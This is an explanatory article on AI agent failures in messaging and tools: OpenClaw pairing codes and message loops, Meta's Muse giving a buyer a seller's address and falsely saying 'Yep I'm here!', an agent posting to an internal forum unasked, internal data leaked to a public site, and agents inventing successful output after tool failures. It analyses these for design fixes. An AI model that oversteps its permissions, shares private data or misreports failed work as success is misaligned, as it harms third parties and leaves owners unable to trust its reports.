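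Owners use a third kind of code, the *setup code*, to connect OpenClaw's phone app to the Gateway. They can request one by sending `/pair` to their Telegram bot. GitLab's *GHSA-7h7g-x2px-94hj* (2026), an advisory of 13 March, reports that these codes contained the Gateway's long-lived password or token, so anyone who found a code in a chat history or a screenshot could extract that credential. The advisory links to version 2026.3.12, which apparently contains the fix.

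| Code | Who normally sees it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Message pairing code | An unapproved person who writes to the agent | Lets that person talk to the agent, once the owner approves |
| WhatsApp QR code | The owner, during setup | Links OpenClaw to the WhatsApp account that scans it |
| Device setup code | The owner, when connecting a phone app | Connects the app; formerly also contained the Gateway's password or token |

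The similar names were probably part of the reason for the alarm. A message such as "Ruth's assistant doesn't know you yet; please ignore this" would have caused less trouble than a code with no explanation.

Pairing might explain the random contacts in Boyd's story, since OpenClaw's *iMessage* lists it as the default for that channel too, but it can hardly explain the 500 messages. Clawdbot's *Pairing*, in the January 2026 edition from before the tool was renamed OpenClaw, says that the agent sends a pairing message roughly once an hour per sender. At that rate, two people could receive about 48 a day between them, so 500 would take more than ten days. Boyd had been using the tool for about a week when Bloomberg published his story. The hourly limit is also hard to reconcile with Gu's statement that every message from his girlfriend triggered a request, unless her messages were more than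 an hour apart.

### How an agent comes to answer itself

A message loop, in which the agent keeps answering echoes of its own messages, could produce hundreds of messages much faster.

The way OpenClaw reads iMessage makes this possible. Orange and Wu explain in *Making iMessage Reliable with OpenClaw* that the software watches `chat.db`, the file where a Mac stores its messages. When a new entry appears, the Gateway processes it. The file also holds messages the account has sent, marked as coming from the owner's side.

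An owner who shares one account with the agent often gives instructions by texting herself, and those instructions have the mark too. The harness therefore can't ignore every marked entry without losing Ruth's instructions, but if it accepts them all, the agent treats its own messages as instructions.

Suppose Ruth texts her own number, "Any jobs tomorrow?" The agent answers, "Two. Shall I send reminders?" A copy of that answer comes back as an incoming message from Ruth's number, which is an approved sender. The harness starts a new run, and the model replies to the question as if Ruth had asked it. That reply comes back too. The check for duplicate deliveries doesn't help, because each reply has a new message number. The model could end the exchange by staying silent, but nothing forces it to.

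The direct remedy is *echo detection*. OpenClaw's February repair, for example, compared incoming messages with recent outgoing ones. The later *fix(imessage): dedupe reflected self-chat duplicates (#38440)* compares the two stored copies with each other. Its test uses a message dated 2 March 2026, "Do you want to report this issue?", and checks that the harness drops the reflected copy after receiving the original.

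For BlueBubbles, a program that OpenClaw then supported as another route to iMessage, OpenClaw describes a similar repair that requires the same chat, text and timestamp. This strict match lets Ruth text "yes" twice without losing the second message, but any small change to the copy defeats the repair.

Delays are another weakness. On Orange and Wu's Mac mini, new messages sometimes waited three to five minutes while the machine was idle, and then the agent processed them all at once. They traced this to macOS grouping its notifications about changes to the file. They did not report a loop, but a check that remembers outgoing messages for only a minute would miss an echo that arrives five minutes late. Comparing the two stored copies should work better, provided both arrive together.

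Boyd's flood of messages came before these repairs, and an echo loop would fit what he described, but this is a guess. The model might instead have called its message tool repeatedly during one run, with no echo involved. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a separate guard against repeated tool calls, which is off by default because it can also block legitimate repeated calls.

### Caps and circuit breakers

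Echo detection only stops the echoes it recognises. A *rate limit* limits the damage from the others by capping how many messages the agent may send in a given time, to one recipient or in total. A *circuit breaker* stops all sending after too many messages, ideally until a person turns sending back on.

As an illustration, take a loop that produces one reply every two seconds for ten minutes. A cap of five a minute has quite different effects depending on what the harness does with the sixth message:

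| Rule | Messages sent in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| No cap | 300 |
| Five a minute, with the excess held back and sent later | 50 |
| Five a minute, with the excess discarded | 5 |
| Five a minute, excess held back, and a breaker that trips when the cap is reached in two consecutive minutes | 10 |

This loop would pass Boyd's 500 messages in under 17 minutes without a cap. Holding back the messages over the cap would stretch that to 100 minutes, which gives the owner a fair chance of noticing.

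Discarding works so well because each message in a simple loop is sent only in reply to the one before. Once the harness discards the sixth reply, no further reply comes back and the loop ends, at least until something restarts it. But the harness may also discard a real answer to Tom.

Catching mass messaging requires a cap on total messages as well as a cap per recipient. With only a limit of five messages a minute to each recipient, an agent could still send 200 messages a minute to 40 contacts, or a single odd message to everyone in the address book.

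OpenClaw has a limit of this type for exchanges between two bots. According to a 24 November 2026 copy of *Bot loop protection*, a pair of bots can exchange 20 messages in 60 seconds, counting both directions, before OpenClaw ignores the pair for another 60 seconds. The limit covers seven chat services, including Discord, Slack and Telegram, but not WhatsApp or iMessage. It also doesn't apply to setups with a single bot or to the filtering of an agent's own messages, so it would not have stopped a loop like the one that may have hit Boyd.

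Slow loops also escape the guard. Two bots that exchange one message every four seconds send only 15 a minute, so they can send 900 in an hour without triggering it. The guard might stop a faster pair after 20 messages. Models often take several seconds to write a reply, so slow loops are realistic. The July edition of OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* claimed that the guard "prevents" endless replies between two bots. The November edition claims only that it "bounds rapid exchanges" and acknowledges that slower ones can continue.

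The code-hosting service GitHub acts earlier in the chain. An example AI agent workflow in its *Rate Limiting Controls* combines a limit of five runs an hour per user with time limits, manual approval and a maximum of one output. The bot's output also doesn't trigger new runs, which prevents the simplest kind of loop at any speed. However, people with write access to a project, who are often the ones running agents, are exempt from the hourly limit by default.

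OpenClaw advises owners to stop a flood of messages by quitting the Mac app or ending the Gateway process, and then to disable direct messages on the risky channels. Messages already sent stay on recipients' phones. On iMessage, the agent can retract them only in a special mode that requires the owner to turn off a core macOS protection.

### What a separate number prevents

GitHub's rule depends on identifying which messages came from the bot. Giving the agent its own phone number or account makes this possible on a chat service too. Because Ruth writes from her own number, the harness can ignore everything the agent's account sends without losing her instructions.

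OpenClaw recommends a dedicated WhatsApp number, partly to reduce confusion when owners text themselves. For iMessage, it describes a setup with a separate Apple ID and a separate Mac user account. Nous Research, which makes the agent tool Hermes, also recommends a separate WhatsApp number and says this lowers the risk of a ban. It suggests that users text themselves for quick setups and tests. *Building a DIY OpenClaw* describes a home-made agent whose Mac mini has its own Apple ID.

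Giving the agent a separate number would probably have prevented both pairing incidents. The mother-in-law and the girlfriend were writing to a person they knew, so their messages would not have reached the agent. Anthropic uses much the same pairing procedure to connect its coding agent, Claude Code, to Telegram. The owner messages a newly created bot and gets the code in reply, so the person who sees the code is normally the one who asked for it.

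The agent also needs its own user account on the Mac. OpenClaw's iMessage channel requires permission to read the Mac's message database, and if the agent runs under Ruth's account, that database contains her private conversations, even if the agent sends from a different number. This is presumably why OpenClaw recommends a separate Mac user as well as a separate Apple ID.

A separate number also doesn't restrict whom the agent messages. If Ruth gives the agent her customer list, it can still send Tom's quote to another customer. It can also still leak an error into Tom's chat or get into a loop with a supplier's automatic reply. But the recipients would not mistake the messages for Ruth's own words, and she could disconnect the number without losing her personal WhatsApp.

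Restricting whom the agent can contact requires a change to its tools. OpenClaw's experimental feature for WhatsApp voice calls, which is off by default, has no field for a phone number. The harness takes the number from the incoming message, so the agent can only call the approved person who asked for the call, even if the model makes a mistake or receives a malicious prompt. A message tool built the same way could still send one person too many messages, but it could not message the user's other contacts unless they had written first.

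## Assistants that passed private information to the wrong people

In the OpenClaw cases, the harness sent text it should have held back, or sent messages to people nobody had chosen. In this section's cases, the software mostly delivered what someone had set it up to deliver, and the harm came from what the messages contained or who could read them. Because of one such message, a stranger came to a man's home in Toronto at night.

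### Muse and the keyboard buyer

Meta announced Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse looks like a text-message thread, runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud and takes more initiative than a typical chatbot.

Later that month Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand sales. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes this as an experiment. One item was a Logitech keyboard listed at 15 Canadian dollars.

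NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes what followed, based on screenshots Robb posted. A message from the seller's side of the chat told the buyer where to collect the keyboard. The buyer said he would try to come that night and would write before setting out, and he later gave a time between 8 and 10 pm. He reached the building at about 9.15 and sent several messages. At 9.27 an automatic reply from Robb's account told him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9.38 and gave Robb a negative rating. According to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Muse then sent the buyer an apology in Robb's name and only afterwards told Robb what had happened.

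The buyer had waited twelve minutes when the false reply arrived, and he stayed another eleven. He might have gone home sooner without the reply.

Most of the exact times come from Muse's summary of its own work in a message to Robb, which is weaker evidence than the chat itself. But EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) relays that the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes, which is consistent with those times. Meta and Robb have disagreed about what he permitted, not about the order of events.

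The harm was small. The two men made up, and the buyer came back and bought something else. Robb, who lives in a building with security, told the Associated Press that it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

### What "Allow Always" covered

Robb at first said he had approved neither the sharing of his address nor the deal. David Singleton of the Muse team replied on X that when Meta had looked into similar reports, Muse had been "following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb answered that Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer had already shown up (both replies are quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*).

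Meta's team then reviewed the records with Robb. During setup, he had chosen "Allow Always" over one-time permission for Muse to send Marketplace messages. EconoTimes reports that Robb learned this permission covered a reply template containing his address. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. Singleton said the review had found "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

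The reports differ on where Muse got the address. According to EconoTimes and SMARTmania, Robb gave it to Muse as the pickup location. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had shared it on his Marketplace profile and then let Muse use the profile. The difference affects how surprised he should have been, because someone who enters a pickup address when setting up an agent presumably expects the agent to give it to somebody, but may not have thought about an address the agent finds in an old profile.

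In either version, one permission covered at least four acts: answering questions, accepting a price, giving out an address and setting a time. All four happen through Marketplace messages, so a permission prompt about those messages doesn't separate them. Arntz (2026) makes the same criticism in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, an article for the security company Malwarebytes: an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit its owner to a meeting.

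Meta describes separate checks for some actions, including sending e-mail and making purchases. By that description, Muse might have had to ask before e-mailing Robb's address to the buyer, but it could send the address through Marketplace without asking. The checks seem to depend more on the type of action than on what information is shared.

Another Meta safeguard, Sentinel, reviews every internet request that Muse makes before it goes out, according to Techlicious. It probably couldn't have helped either, because a reply to an interested buyer, sent through a service the owner had approved, would presumably have looked like a normal request.

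Muse also seems to have suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item he was selling. Meta acknowledged the error without further comment. Robb's instruction was clear here and the agent didn't follow it, so a better-worded permission prompt than "Allow Always" would not have helped. The harness could enforce a minimum price if the agent had to submit offers as numbers in a form, but it can't easily do so while the agent negotiates in ordinary sentences.

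TechCentral's *Meta's new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026) says Meta's own staff reported before the launch that the agent had bypassed guardrails and exposed users' photos. If so, that was a more serious fault than the one Robb encountered, because Muse apparently broke no rules when it shared his address.

### Contextual integrity and the home address

Meta reviewed whether Muse had permission to send the message, while Robb complained that this buyer shouldn't have had his address yet. His complaint could be valid even if Muse had permission, because permission to use a service doesn't determine who may learn what through it.

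In the 2000s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of privacy, called *contextual integrity*, that deals with this second question. People give out information in a particular setting, such as a doctor's surgery or a sale, and each setting has norms about who may pass on what to whom. On her account, a transfer of information violates privacy if it breaks those norms, whether or not the information is secret.

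The theory describes any transfer of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the "transmission principle". If Tom gives Ruth his address so that she can repair his fuse box, she can pass it to the apprentice who will do the work. If her agent sends it to the next customer on her list, the agent breaks the norm, even if many of Tom's neighbours already know the address.

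Robb's address was not secret either. Couriers and friends had it, and he wanted buyers to have it eventually. Several transfers of the same address come out quite differently:

| Who receives the address | Condition | Does it fit the norms of a private sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who asks about the keyboard | None | No, for most sellers |
| A buyer | Robb has accepted the offer and agreed a time | Yes |
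| A buyer | Muse has accepted the offer and agreed a time, and Robb has been told | Probably, if he delegated the sale |
| A buyer | Muse has accepted the offer and agreed a time, and Robb doesn't know | No |

The last row shows what happened. The sender, recipient, subject and type of information were all ordinary for a second-hand sale, and only the condition was wrong. A human assistant with the same instructions might well have given the buyer the address too. But almost any assistant would then have told Robb, "Someone is coming for the keyboard between eight and ten." Robb could then have been at home, named another place or called off the visit. So the failure to tell Robb was arguably worse than the disclosure to the buyer.

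A template can't check a condition of this kind, because it contains the address from the start. Meta says the system around Muse lets it use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them, and an address could be handled the same way. The model would write a placeholder such as `[pickup address]`, and the harness would fill it in only after the owner had confirmed the visit. The model couldn't reveal the address by misjudging the situation, because it would never have had it.

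This makes the buyer wait until Robb looks at his phone, and the buyer may buy another keyboard in the meantime. It also interrupts Robb, who turned on an agent precisely to avoid that. Arntz suggests that sellers use a public meeting place, which is simpler and needs no software change.

Contextual integrity doesn't cover the "Yep I'm here!" reply, which was wrong because it was false, whether or not Robb minded sharing his whereabouts. The buyer also had no reliable way to tell which messages came from software. Robb proposed labeling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". From that label, the buyer outside would at least have known that nobody had checked whether the seller was home.

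The theory does help with people who never chose to use an agent. Veronica Rivera, who researches cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent reading its owner's texts also reads what friends and family wrote, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". They sent those texts to a person under the norms of a private conversation, and the owner's consent to Muse doesn't obviously cover what they wrote.

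A second dispute about Muse concerned such messages. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. Magazine, reported that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac without his permission, including those from Apple's Messages app. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the integration was "entirely opt-in" and needed two settings, one from Apple and one in Muse. Aten said he had granted neither permission. On 2 October Apple announced new Mac controls in response to the access agents were getting, without naming Muse or any other product.

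When Muse launched in Britain, the data protection regulator brought up the same group of people. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), from November, says the regulator had told Meta before the launch that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. It isn't clear how someone like the keyboard buyer could control how Muse uses his data, since he had no Muse settings to change and may not have known he was writing to an agent.

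### An agent's post on Meta's internal forum

Six months before the keyboard sale, an agent inside Meta contributed to a much larger exposure of data. Cressler (2026) describes the incident in *When AI agents go rogue*, a post on the blog of Agno, whose software lets developers add approval steps to agents. At least part of the account comes from TechCrunch.

In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an AI agent to help analyse a post on an internal forum. The agent did so, then published its answer on the forum without asking anyone. Another employee read the answer and acted on it. Within minutes, large amounts of company and user data became visible to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted two hours, according to TechCrunch, and Meta put the incident in its second-highest severity class, "Sev 1".

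Cressler does not report that the agent touched Meta's user data or included any in its post. The agent's own unauthorised act was to post to a whole forum an answer that one engineer had requested, so that engineer lost the chance to check it before others relied on it. The employee's action then exposed the data. Meta's systems also contributed by allowing one employee to expose that much within minutes.

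The colleague could have done the same thing if the engineer had personally pasted the answer into the forum. This weakens Cressler's conclusion that a single confirmation prompt would have avoided the exposure. A prompt would have helped only if the engineer had declined to share the answer, either after spotting the risk in the advice or out of reluctance to publish something unchecked. People often hesitate at that point, so the prompt might have worked, but Cressler writes for a company that sells such prompts and states the case too strongly.

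Cressler doesn't say whether the advice was wrong or the employee misapplied correct advice, or whether the employee thought a colleague had written it. If the employee did think so, a label on the post would have been a simple safeguard, much like the one Robb suggested for Marketplace. If the employee knew the answer came from an agent and followed it anyway, it would have been more useful to require a second person's approval for any change that widens access to user data, whoever recommends it.

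In terms of contextual integrity, the agent chose the wrong recipient. The engineer had asked for help with a forum post, which an agent could read as a request to reply on the forum. A person would more likely have distinguished "help me understand this" from "answer this for me".

### The Gemini text message

Robb and Meta had records to review. In a South Korean case from January 2026, the user and the maker disagree about a single screen tap, and nobody has published a record of it.

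On 29 January, the South Korean broadcaster SBS News reported a claim that a user of Google's assistant Gemini had posted online. The user wrote that they had been discussing an imaginary scenario about entering China illegally, and that Gemini had written a kind of declaration of illegal entry and sent it as a real text message to someone they knew but weren't close to. They said the message went out in the early hours of the morning, even though they had challenged Gemini about why it was sending it.

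Gemini can send texts on Android phones, so the ability itself was not a malfunction. According to Google, Gemini asks whether to send a message and doesn't send it if the user protests instead of choosing "yes". Google therefore suggested that the user might have pressed "yes" and protested only afterwards.

Google's explanation is plausible, because people do tap buttons without reading them, particularly late at night in the middle of a long chat. But Google infers that the software worked correctly from how it is supposed to work, and the user's claim is that it didn't work that way. Singleton's first reply to Robb had a similar weakness, since it relied on earlier complaints before anyone had examined Robb's. The records later showed that Robb had given a permission, though a broader one than he thought.

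Even if the user did press "yes", the suggestion also doesn't explain why Gemini offered to text a piece of fiction to a particular contact. The user may have mentioned the person's name, or asked for the declaration in words that sounded like a request to send it. Neither would do much to justify offering to send an unusual message to a distant acquaintance before dawn.

The Korea Herald reports that other users, mostly on Android, then described similar experiences, and that some claimed the AI had started phone calls. These accounts make it less likely that the original report was made up, but they don't help much in distinguishing a software fault from accidental taps, because a confirmation button that is easy to press by mistake would produce the same complaints from many people.

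A time-stamped log of the conversation and the phone's actions could settle it. The three main explanations predict different entries:

| Explanation | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| The user pressed "yes" by accident | The question, then a tap on "yes", then the message, with the protest after the tap |
| Gemini misread the protest as consent | The question, then the typed protest, then the message, with no tap |
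| Gemini never asked | The message without any question before it |

The log would have to come from the harness or the phone. Gemini's explanation for sending the text would be of little use, since a model can produce a plausible reason for something it has no record of. A screenshot from the user would help if it included the question and the times, but it could leave out a button that disappeared after the tap. Google could also try to reproduce the fault by answering the question with various protests, including short, ambiguous ones in Korean. Reproducing the fault would show that it exists, but failing to reproduce it would not rule it out.

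SBS notes that there was no second safeguard after the "yes". Asking the same question again would probably get another careless tap. A better question would show the recipient's name and the full text on the screen, giving the user a reason to stop. A ten-second delay with a cancel button would also have helped this user, who objected almost at once.

### Internal material on outside platforms

Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, runs ClawdINT, a website where AI agents research current events and publish scored assessments. When the site was about a week old, an OpenClaw agent published an assessment there that leaked material from a security firm's internal platform for cyber threat information. In *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, Olejnik calls the assessment well structured and of very high quality. Someone from the organisation behind the platform asked him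 to take it down, and he did so immediately. His post must date from after 30 January 2026, when OpenClaw took its present name.

The agent had correctly labelled the source of the analysis, so the post already contained, in a sense, the information the agent needed to hold the text back. But a source label helps readers judge how far to trust a text and doesn't limit who may read it. Olejnik asks whether anyone has made a "TLP" for AI agents, referring to the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that security teams put on documents to show how widely they may be shared. Such a label would help only if the harness enforced it, for instance by blocking public posts of anything marked internal. A model that only reads the label may ignore it, or may paraphrase the document into a new text that carries no label.

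Olejnik writes that the agent did exactly what it should have done and simply had broader access than intended. That is true of the software, which could read the internal platform and publish, and did both, but it seems a little generous. A new employee at the firm would probably have guessed that internal threat analysis doesn't belong on a public website, and owners reasonably hope for the same from an agent that can write such good assessments. Olejnik's practical advice is still sound, because the firm could have been certain of preventing the leak by giving the agent only one of the two kinds of access.

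The same advice would apply to an incident that Shane Mac, chief executive of the messaging company XMTP Labs, described to Business Insider on 9 October 2026. According to a one-sentence summary by the Russian site MirTesen, an AI agent leaked his data into a company chat. The summary is second-hand and gives no cause. But an agent connected to both a person's private accounts and their workplace chat could leak data this way at any time, and using separate agents for home and work at least removes the most direct way for it to happen.

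### Leak rates in tests

Incidents like these show that assistants can leak private information, but not how often they do. Researchers have tried to measure the rate by giving agents made-up private information and a task that could lead them to pass it on.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, expanded privacy norms, described in the terms of contextual integrity, into short stories and then into records of an agent at work, including the e-mails or notes it had read. The model had to write the last step, such as a message to a named person, and the researchers checked whether that message gave away the sensitive item. Even with an added instruction to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%. The models did better when asked directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable. A model may therefore answer questions about privacy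 correctly and still leak information during a task, so such questions are a poor way to test an agent.

A later benchmark, *MAGPIE* (2025) by Juneja and colleagues, has 200 tasks in which several agents must reach an agreement and each holds private information relevant to the outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%, despite explicit instructions not to reveal it.

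These higher figures don't mean that models got worse, because *PrivacyLens* counts cases with a leak, while *MAGPIE* measures how much of the information leaked. *MAGPIE*'s tasks also pressure agents to disclose something to reach a deal. Haggling over a keyboard is closer to those tasks, since the buyer needs an address before he can collect it.

All four models predate the current generation, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 are far out of date. Newer models may leak much less, and neither benchmark tested Muse. But in both benchmarks, models leaked substantially even after the researchers told them to keep the information private, so an owner shouldn't rely on a sentence in the setup prompt to protect an address. Keeping the address out of the model's input until someone has agreed to the visit would work regardless of how strong the model is.

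## What a model should say when a tool fails, and to whom

When a tool fails, somebody usually needs to know, but rarely everyone in the conversation. An *error leak* is an internal error message that reaches a third party. A *silent failure* is a failed action that nobody hears about, or that the agent reports as a success. Preventing one can easily cause the other, because hiding every error leaves the agent's owner unaware of broken tools, while showing every error exposes information about her accounts to her customers.

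### Messages from the harness and messages from the model

When a tool fails, the harness can send the chat a notice that a programmer wrote in advance, or the model can read the error and describe it in its own words. Only the second is model behaviour, so training a model to be more honest or more discreet does not affect notices that the harness sends by itself.

An OpenClaw owner described this difference in a *Feature Request*, issue 20284 on the project's GitHub page. The owner had given the agent standing instructions to respond gracefully when the `sessions_send` tool failed, but the harness still put its own error message into the chat before the agent's reply. The setting `messages.suppressToolErrors` didn't help, because it hid errors only from tools that change nothing and still showed errors from tools that send, write or run commands. That exception is arguably reasonable, since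 an owner who doesn't hear about a failed write may believe that it happened.

The harness can also report success itself: *Agents*, a change to OpenClaw's code, makes it send "Done" with a tick when the tools have run successfully and the model has written no final text. The user therefore gets a reply, but a tool can run without an error and still achieve nothing. *Tool & MCP Failure Errors*, a third-party list of agent faults, includes calls that return a success code with an empty result, which the agent treats as a success. For example, if a calendar service returned an empty list for a suspended account, every day would look free to the agent.

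Sometimes the harness leaves the explanation to the model. According to a comment in OpenClaw's code, users shouldn't see certain recoverable errors if they already have a reply, because the model should have retried. Text that accompanies a tool call, such as "Let me check", doesn't count as a reply. This is sensible when the model tries a wrong file name and then finds the right one. But the harness only checks that a reply exists. If the model ignores such an error and writes "All confirmed", the harness may withhold the warning that would have contradicted it.

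### A supplier, a delivery date and a declined card

Suppose Marek, who supplies Ruth's fuse boxes, writes to her agent, "Can you confirm Tuesday at eight for the delivery?" The agent requests Tuesday's entries, and the calendar service returns `402: subscription suspended, card ending 4417 declined`. The agent can't tell whether Ruth is free, and retrying won't help until she pays.

| What Marek receives | Cost to Marek | Cost to Ruth |
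|---|---|---|
| The raw error | He still has no date | He learns that her card failed, and she hears of the fault only if he mentions it |
| Nothing | He can't tell whether anyone read his question | She may lose the delivery slot, and later questions will fail too |
| "Tuesday at eight is confirmed" | He may drive to a locked workshop | She has an appointment she doesn't know about |
| "I can't confirm Tuesday yet. I've passed your question to Ruth", with a full report to her | He has to wait | She has to interrupt her work and answer him herself |

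The raw error is at least true, and Marek can phone Ruth. But he delivers first and bills later, so he has reason to care about a declined card. He might start asking for payment in advance because of a calendar subscription that costs a few pounds a month, and Ruth would struggle to guess why.

The false confirmation is worse because Marek has no reason to check it. With the other three replies, he at least knows he doesn't have an answer. After the false confirmation, nobody notices the mistake until eight on Tuesday morning, when it is too late to fix easily.

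The holding reply leaves out the billing problem without inventing another explanation. "The calendar is down for maintenance" would be a lie, even though it would protect Ruth's privacy equally well. The agent should tell Ruth what Marek asked, the complete error, the exact words it sent him, and that it booked nothing. She can then answer Marek from memory and renew her card.

This only works if the report arrives. If it doesn't, "I've passed your question to Ruth" is also a false report of success. The model should therefore mention the report only after the harness has confirmed delivery. It also shouldn't promise an answer by five o'clock, since Ruth may be busy until six. OpenClaw had a related fault before version 2026.6.11. According to its notes, some users were promised completion updates that might never arrive. The developers fixed this by blocking the background work that could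 get stranded.

Sending the two messages to different places is technically simple. OpenClaw already lets owners set a separate destination for failure alerts from scheduled jobs, and the same June release fixed a Telegram bug in which those alerts could fail to reach that destination. Ruth would need the same separation for ordinary conversations.

The example is fairly simple because the agent was only reading the calendar. If it had been adding the delivery when the connection dropped, it might have been unable to determine whether the entry existed. Reporting that the booking failed could be as wrong as reporting that it worked, and a second attempt could create a duplicate. OpenClaw had this type of fault in its own database. According to Releasebot's copy of the notes for version 2026.9.37, the software now recognises completed writes even when the result can't be passed back, which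 avoids an "unsafe replay". An honest report therefore sometimes needs a third status, "unknown", and advice to check before trying again.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, released on 29 October 2026, is organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, what it knows and what it is uncertain about, which clearly rules out the false confirmation. Care, another of the values, means attending to the circumstances of those affected, which seems broad enough to include Marek.

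The Spec also covers side effects, the changes an agent causes while doing its task. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a September 2025 principle that the assistant should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the October 2026 version makes this a user-level principle and gives clearer guidance on authorisation.

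A rule's level determines who can change it. In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but users and developers can explicitly override a user-level default (OpenAI, 2025). If that still holds, Ruth can tell her agent to stop reporting every small side effect. She may well want to if it messages her about each calendar entry. But the agent presumably still couldn't claim that a failed booking succeeded, since the Spec treats honesty separately.

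Deciding whom the model should tell is harder. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI wanted the assistant to be explicit when it couldn't fulfil an instruction, with an exception for privileged information. But OpenAI acknowledged that an assistant inside another company's application "has no way of knowing" whether the developer and the end user are different people, or what the end user sees.

Under that edition's rules, what the model should tell Marek would depend on how the harness labels his message. If the harness passes his question to the model as a user message, Marek is the person whose instruction failed, and the model should tell him so explicitly. If it passes the question as quoted text or a tool result, his words carry no authority by themselves, and the model should report the failure to Ruth. A programmer may have chosen the label months earlier without thinking about suppliers.

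OpenAI has since added sections on being clear about capabilities and limits and on considering context carefully. Better use of context could help a model recognise that Marek is a supplier, provided the harness identifies who is writing and who will read the reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That criticism applies here, because the agent clearly shouldn't lie to Marek, but how much it should tell him is much less obvious.

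Anthropic's counterpart is a written "constitution" for its model Claude. The version published in January 2026 distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude acts on, from everyone else it deals with. Claude should almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone in either group, including by creating a false impression with technically true statements. It should be honest and considerate towards people who aren't its principals, such as the other side in a negotiation, without representing their interests.

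This fits Marek's position quite closely. It rules out the false confirmation and the maintenance excuse, and lets Claude keep the declined card private. It is less clear whether Claude has to tell someone who isn't a principal about a failure without being asked. Being considerate probably calls for a holding reply when Marek is about to load his van, but Ruth may have told Claude not to answer suppliers when it's unsure. Silence wouldn't be a lie, though Marek could still lose a morning because of it.

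Both documents describe the companies' aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

### Reports of invented success

Users have reported agents that invented results after a tool failed, which is worse than omitting the failure. *Agent fabricates successful execution output after tool failure*, a report by the GitHub user enchantress1016, describes an OpenClaw agent running in NemoClaw's sandbox. A tool call failed because the sandbox had no `python` command. The agent then reported success, made up output and file paths, and confirmed that it had saved the work.

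*Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, describes issue 60497 in OpenClaw's issue tracker. A user asked for a script to read a table of data and print basic statistics. The tool returned `python: command not found`. The agent still gave column names and row counts, and told the user that the script was in the workspace, but no such file existed there.

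The two reports are so similar that they may describe the same fault, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The cause is also uncertain. According to the DEV post, the model received the error and invented a result anyway, but enchantress1016 suspected OpenClaw's agent loop, the part of the harness that passes results back to the model. If the harness lost the error, better training for honesty would only partly help, because the model might not have known that anything had failed. A copy of the model's exact input would show whether the error reached it.

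A link from `python` to `python3` in the sandbox would have prevented this particular failure, as enchantress1016 pointed out. Anyone who had seen the one-line error could have found that fix quickly, but the invented answer gave the user no reason to look for one. An agent can also be wrong about what is possible after a failure, as when Replit's coding agent wrongly told a user that he couldn't recover a deleted database.

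These reports show that an agent can claim success when a tool has failed, but not how often, because people open issues about made-up results and rarely about correctly reported errors. To measure the rate, a tester would have to make tools fail on purpose and compare the agent's final message with the harness's record of what happened. The failures should include timeouts and empty results as well as clear error messages, because a model that handles one kind well may miss another.

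Measuring false reports as a share of all tasks can also hide how often a model misreports a failure. Suppose Ruth's agent does 50 tasks a day, a tool fails in one of them, and the model claims success after one failure in ten. Only 0.2% of all tasks then end in a false report, but Ruth would get one about every ten days, and each tool failure would have a one-in-ten chance of going unnoticed.

A test would also need to count error leaks separately from honesty. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect honesty score by pasting every raw error into Marek's chat. The tester should vary who reads the reply, and check whether the owner learned enough to fix the problem and whether the third party learned more than they needed.

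### OpenClaw's November change

OpenClaw's November release, version 2026.11.3, deals with a simpler kind of silent failure, in which the agent calls a tool, the tool fails, and the model writes nothing afterwards. According to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, OpenClaw now reports such failures "instead of silently ending a user-addressed turn as a success".

Under the old behaviour, Marek could have asked his question and received nothing, while the harness treated the turn as successful. If Ruth had later searched her records for failed turns, she might not have found his.

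The change applies to "unanswered" failures. If the model responds to the billing error with "Tuesday is confirmed", the failure presumably counts as answered, so the new report wouldn't appear. The release therefore addresses cases where the model doesn't reply, but the model or some other check must still prevent false claims of success. The brief note also doesn't distinguish an owner's chat from a supplier's. If the report goes to whoever wrote the message, Marek learns that something failed, which helps him, but Ruth may still not know.

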